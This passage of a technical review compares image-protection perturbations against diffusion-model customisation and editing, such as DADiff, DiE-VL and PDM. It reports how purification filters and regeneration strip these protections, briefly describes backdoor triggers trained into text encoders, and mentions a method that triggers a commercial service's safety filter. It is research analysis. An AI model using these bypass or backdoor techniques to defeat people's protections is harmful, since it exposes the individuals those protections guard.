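| SimAC | 1.00, no faces | 0.13, 0.45 | 0.23, 0.48 | 0.30, 0.44 |
| DisDiff | 0.87, 0.21 | 0.17, 0.47 | 0.23, 0.45 | 0.13, 0.48 |

DisDiff is the most relevant case because, like DADiff, it attacks cross-attention. Its protection almost disappeared under all three treatments, two of which are filters that anyone can run with free software. Anti-DreamBooth kept a little of its effect after filtering. Chen and colleagues report the same trend for other people, including a second person for whom SimAC's FDFR fell from 0.97 to 0 after DiffPure.

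DiffPure needed about four seconds to purify a picture, whereas DADiff takes 39 minutes to protect one. Newer attacks may be even harder to withstand. *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-stage bypass that defeats current protections more effectively than DiffPure or GrIDPure.

### Attacking the purifier

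A protector could try to optimise the perturbation through the purifier, so that it still affects fine-tuning after purification. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* gives two reasons why this is difficult. Tracking gradients through only five denoising steps of a small purifier takes up to 25 GB of memory, and the purifier's random noise changes the result far more than the perturbation does.

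The paper's method, AntiPure, attacks the purifier so the cleaned picture contains artefacts for the exploiter's model to learn. It raises the purifier's denoising loss and increases the finest detail in the image the purifier predicts. It also makes the purifier's noise predictions more similar across timesteps, so the purifier responds less to how much noise is present.

A prompt can't guide this attack because the purifier receives only an image and a timestep, and has no text encoder or cross-attention. DADiff's alignment loss therefore couldn't act on the purifier, and its effect on the pixels would have to survive the purifier's reconstruction before fine-tuning began.

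After 40 iterations of GrIDPure, customised models reproduced VGGFace2 faces with an ISM of 0.55 for AntiPure and 0.59 for Anti-DreamBooth. On CelebA-HQ the scores were 0.61 and 0.64, compared with 0.69 for photographs that were neither protected nor purified. The detector still found a face in at least 90% of the pictures generated from AntiPure-protected photographs. The paper acknowledges that the artefacts may not hide the person's identity, but argues that they help people recognise the picture as fake. The comparison doesn't include unprotected photographs purified in the same way, so purification itself may have caused part of the remaining drop in ISM.

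DADiff computes its embedding with the original text encoder, so a side experiment in the paper tests whether it matters if the encoder changes during training. The experiment ran Anti-DreamBooth's attack directly on the latents, once with the surrogate's text encoder frozen and once with it trained. It then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each result, again with the encoder frozen or trained. The paper reports no significant difference between the set-ups.

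This is weak reassurance, because the evidence consists of sample pictures and both sides used the same prompt, "a photo of sks person". Li and colleagues had found that training the encoder mattered when the exploiter changed the prompt.

Much of a pixel attack's strength seems to come from the autoencoder's image encoder, which never receives the prompt. In the same experiment, perturbing the latents directly, which skips this encoder, made the attack much weaker. The altered latents decoded to pictures in an odd style, and the customised model reproduced that style.

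### Edits that follow the prompt more closely

Protection can even help an exploiter who edits a photograph without fine-tuning a model. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), a different team from DADiff's, used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit protected and unprotected versions of the same pictures. For more than 8,000 captioned photographs, they wrote one new prompt close to the original caption and another unrelated to it, such as "Two cats lounging on a couch". They also used the model to change the style of photographs and paintings.

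Two automatic scores, CLIP-S and PAC-S++, measured how well each edited picture matched its prompt. The table gives the share of cases where the protected version matched at least as well as the unprotected one. A perturbation with no systematic effect would give about 50%.

| Protection | Edit | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | Prompt close to the caption | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| PhotoGuard | Unrelated prompt | 61.5% | 67.8% |
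| PhotoGuard | New style for a photograph | 77.5% | 68.4% |
| Mist | New style for a painting | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| Glaze | New style for a painting | 54.1% | 56.9% |

The effect is small for paintings and large when PhotoGuard's pictures receive a new style. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues attribute the effect to how image-to-image editing works. The program adds noise to the picture's latent, then removes it guided by the prompt. A protected picture's latents remain noisier throughout, so the model treats more of the picture as noise to replace with content from the prompt. To test this explanation, they replaced PhotoGuard's perturbation with random noise that had a standard deviation of 5 brightness levels. Average agreement with the prompt again rose in every setting.

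Their conclusion that exploiters get better edits goes further than these scores allow, because the scores measure agreement with the text and ignore how much of the original picture remains. An edit that shows two cats and nothing of the original photograph would score very well, but the person in the photograph might welcome an edit that no longer shows them. The results do support the claim that a perturbation can weaken the picture's influence and strengthen the prompt's. Son and colleagues' inpainting results also support this, since some disrupted pictures matched the exploiter's prompt better than undisturbed ones.

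This matters for any perturbation that works through the prompt, because to stop an edit it has to disrupt the model's response to the exploiter's words, and the noise it adds may strengthen that response. Common measures can hide this problem. For example, LPIPS, which is used to evaluate several of the attention attacks, rises whenever the protected edit looks different from the normal one, even if it follows the instruction more closely. A fair test would also measure agreement with the prompt and compare the perturbation with random noise of the same size. The finding doesn't carry over directly to customisation, where the model generates new pictures from pure noise.

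### Several text encoders and shared attention

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has one text encoder. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that SDXL and FLUX have two, Stable Diffusion 3 has three and HiDream-I1 has four. DADiff's embedding would therefore cover only part of the text input in these models. An attacker would have to optimise several embeddings together or work out which ones matter.

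The answer may depend on what the attack is meant to change. *Tuning Just Enough* studies backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a text encoder. In Stable Diffusion 3, the smallest set of encoders the attacker had to alter depended on whether the trigger was meant to replace the whole picture, one object, the style or an action. These attacks change the encoders' weights, so the result is only weak evidence about attacks on the embeddings.

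Newer models also combine text and image differently. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a pixel perturbation can change only the queries in cross-attention. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX process text and image tokens in the same attention layers. After the first layer, the text tokens contain information from the image, so a perturbation can change their keys and values too. An effect found by changing the prompt might therefore be easier to reproduce by perturbing pixels in these models, but there appears to be no published test of this.

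Shared attention also makes the competition between picture and prompt explicit. An editor such as FLUX.1 Kontext receives a reference picture, an instruction and the noisy picture it is generating. Each position in the new picture divides its attention among all three. If $a$, $b$ and $r$ are the shares for the instruction, the new picture and the reference,

$$a+b+r=1.$$

Suppose the instruction receives 0.2 of the editor's attention, the reference photograph 0.5, and the remaining input 0.3. If a perturbation removes all attention to the photograph and leaves the other two shares in proportion, the instruction's share doubles to $0.2/(0.2+0.3)=0.4$.

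Shen, Cui and Yang (2025) protect photographs in *DeContext as Defense* by weakening attention to the reference. Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) strengthen it in *Copying As Defense*. Their perturbation brings $r$ close to 1 for every position in a few early layers, which leaves little attention for the instruction, so the editor tends to return a degraded copy of the photograph. They first confirmed this effect of $r$ by setting the attention weights by hand. With a black reference picture, the model still drew what the instruction described when $r$ was removed, but produced a black picture when $r$ was forced to 1.

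On full-body pictures with FLUX.1 Kontext, 81.6% of edits succeeded without protection, 24.9% with DeContext and 5.1% with the copying method. The copying method did worse on the same kind of picture with another editor, FIBO Edit, where 56.4% of edits succeeded, compared with 47.6% for a method that attacks the model's prediction error. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test purification. Their method doesn't need an adversarial prompt because it weakens the influence of any instruction.

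### Editors whose prompt encoder receives the picture

Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit give the photograph and the instruction to a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, and use its output to guide generation. Changing the photograph's pixels therefore changes the prompt embedding itself. The protector avoids DADiff's main difficulty, which is imitating the effect of an altered embedding further inside the model.

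*DiE-VL* takes advantage of this. The vision-language model processes the picture first, so the vectors for the instruction's words depend on the picture. The method perturbs the pixels to make these vectors, and the picture's own, less similar (by cosine similarity) to those the original picture gives. During optimisation it chooses among 60 combinations of system prompts and instructions, and more often picks those whose instruction vectors have changed least. This resembles searching a fixed list for the prompts that best withstand the perturbation.

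The test used 200 editing tasks with new instructions and a budget of 16/255. Another AI model scored each edit from 0 to 10 on how well it followed the instruction, so lower scores mean stronger protection.

| Protection | Step1X-Edit | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.85 | 9.29 |
| AdvDM | 8.15 | 9.16 |
| DeContext | 6.94 | 8.49 |
| NullEdit | 5.70 | 8.42 |
| DiE-VL | 1.10 | 2.39 |

In an ablation, the average rating over both editors was about 5.3 when the attack changed only the picture's vectors, 3.3 when it changed only the instruction's, and 1.7 when it changed both. This is strong evidence that a pixel perturbation can work by corrupting the prompt's representation. But the method only moves the vectors away from their normal values and never searches for a harmful embedding to imitate.

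Both editors use the same vision-language model that the protector attacked, so the test doesn't show whether the protection works on editors that use a different one. JPEG compression at quality 80 raised the rating on Qwen-Image-Edit from 2.0 to 6.5, although the optimisation had allowed for compression at that level. On Step1X-Edit, the rating rose only from 1.3 to 2.1.

DiE-VL and NullEdit are the closest to prompt-guided protection on the newest editors, and Zhang and colleagues' prompt search, TDAE, also had some effect on Stable Diffusion 3. All three protect against editing, and none uses an adversarial embedding as a target. There appears to be no published test of a prompt-guided perturbation against fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX on a person's photographs. A survey, *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), names DeContext and Flux-Guard as protections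 for recent editors but does not describe either as using an adversarial prompt.

The protector can't compute gradients through a commercial service's model. *MIRAGE* (2026) instead tries to make the service's safety filter reject the protected picture, using a perturbation optimised on several public models. Using both the whole picture and parts of it raised the success rate on Grok from 17% to 75% at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

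### Customisation without fine-tuning

Some tools, such as IP-Adapter FaceID and InstantID, copy a face from a single photograph without fine-tuning the generator. They pass the photograph through a face-recognition network and feed the resulting vector into the denoiser through extra cross-attention layers. The person's identity therefore bypasses the text encoder, and a perturbation designed to spoil fine-tuning has no fine-tuning to disrupt.

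*DLADiff* found that the older methods help little here. On CelebA-HQ, generated faces had an ISM of about 0.41 with FaceID and 0.61 with InstantID, whether the protection was Mist, Anti-DreamBooth, DisDiff or Anti-Diffusion. The face-recognition networks still matched the protected photographs to the originals almost perfectly, with similarities of at least 0.95.

DLADiff therefore adds two perturbations. The first, with a budget of 7/255, disrupts fine-tuning by changing attention maps. The second, with a budget of 11/255, uses PGD to move the face's vector away from the original in several recognition networks. DLADiff lowered ISM to 0.04 with FaceID and 0.05 with InstantID. With only the first perturbation, the scores stayed at 0.40 and 0.62, so all of the protection against these tools came from the second, which involves no prompt. The paper doesn't make clear whether the recognition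 networks used in the test were different from those it attacked.

*DLADiff* adds to the doubts about DADiff's adversarial embedding, which comes from the original model. The paper argues that the original model's attention is a poor guide because fine-tuning changes it. To disrupt fine-tuning, its method therefore takes reference maps from a model already fine-tuned on the person's clean photographs. Without this reference model, the protection was weaker, and ISM rose from 0.10 to 0.16.

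### Protecting a photograph in one second

Park and colleagues train a small diffusion model to generate perturbations, which avoids a separate optimisation for each photograph. This protective diffusion model (PDM) first learns from perturbations made with PGD. Further training rewards it for perturbations that still work after JPEG compression, resizing or added noise. It protects a new photograph in about a second on a consumer graphics card, far faster than DADiff.

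It is also stronger than the nine methods they compared it with. The table gives the combined scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each score is ISM times the share of pictures with a face, and a lower score means stronger protection.

| Treatment before training | Unprotected | Anti-DreamBooth | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.308 | 0.070 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.420 | 0.399 | 0.123 |
| Reduced to half size | 0.415 | 0.366 | 0.176 |
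| WebP, quality 75 | 0.437 | 0.420 | 0.221 |
| Noisy upscaling | 0.408 | 0.409 | 0.411 |
| Regeneration with FLUX | 0.389 | 0.430 | 0.373 |

PDM withstands light processing well, including WebP compression, which its training didn't cover. The two treatments that rebuild the picture with a large image model removed nearly all the protection. Protection also weakened when the exploiter used SDXL, a newer generator. In that test, PDM scored 0.461, compared with 0.662 for unprotected photographs, and the five older methods gave no protection. PDM's perturbations were slightly more visible than those of most rivals, but a weaker version, less visible than most rivals, still protected faces better than all of them.

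Much of this strength comes from the objective. Let $r_p$ be the denoiser's error on the protected picture, meaning its predicted noise minus the true noise, and let $r_t$ be its average error on a fixed target picture. The method increases

$$\frac{\langle r_p,r_t\rangle}{\lVert r_t\rVert},$$

which is the part of the error that points in the target's direction. If that direction is (1, 0), an error of (4, 0) scores 4 and an error of (3, 4) scores only 3, although the second has the higher denoising loss (25 against 16).

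Park and colleagues compared this objective with others in the same PGD attack:

| What the perturbation does | Size of the error | Protection score |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 40.5 | 0.406 |
| Increases the error in any direction | 57.4 | 0.346 |
| Makes the error match the target's | 33.2 | 0.360 |
| Increases the error in the target's direction | 52.1 | 0.069 |

The perturbation with the largest error gave only slight protection. Park and colleagues suggest that a shared direction works better because the exploiter's model then learns the same mistake from every protected picture. This supports DADiff's idea of giving a perturbation a target, but casts doubt on how it chooses that target. Its first stage looks for the embedding with the highest denoising loss, and high loss was a poor predictor of protection here. PDM takes its target from a picture, so whether an adversarial embedding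 could supply an equally useful direction remains untested.
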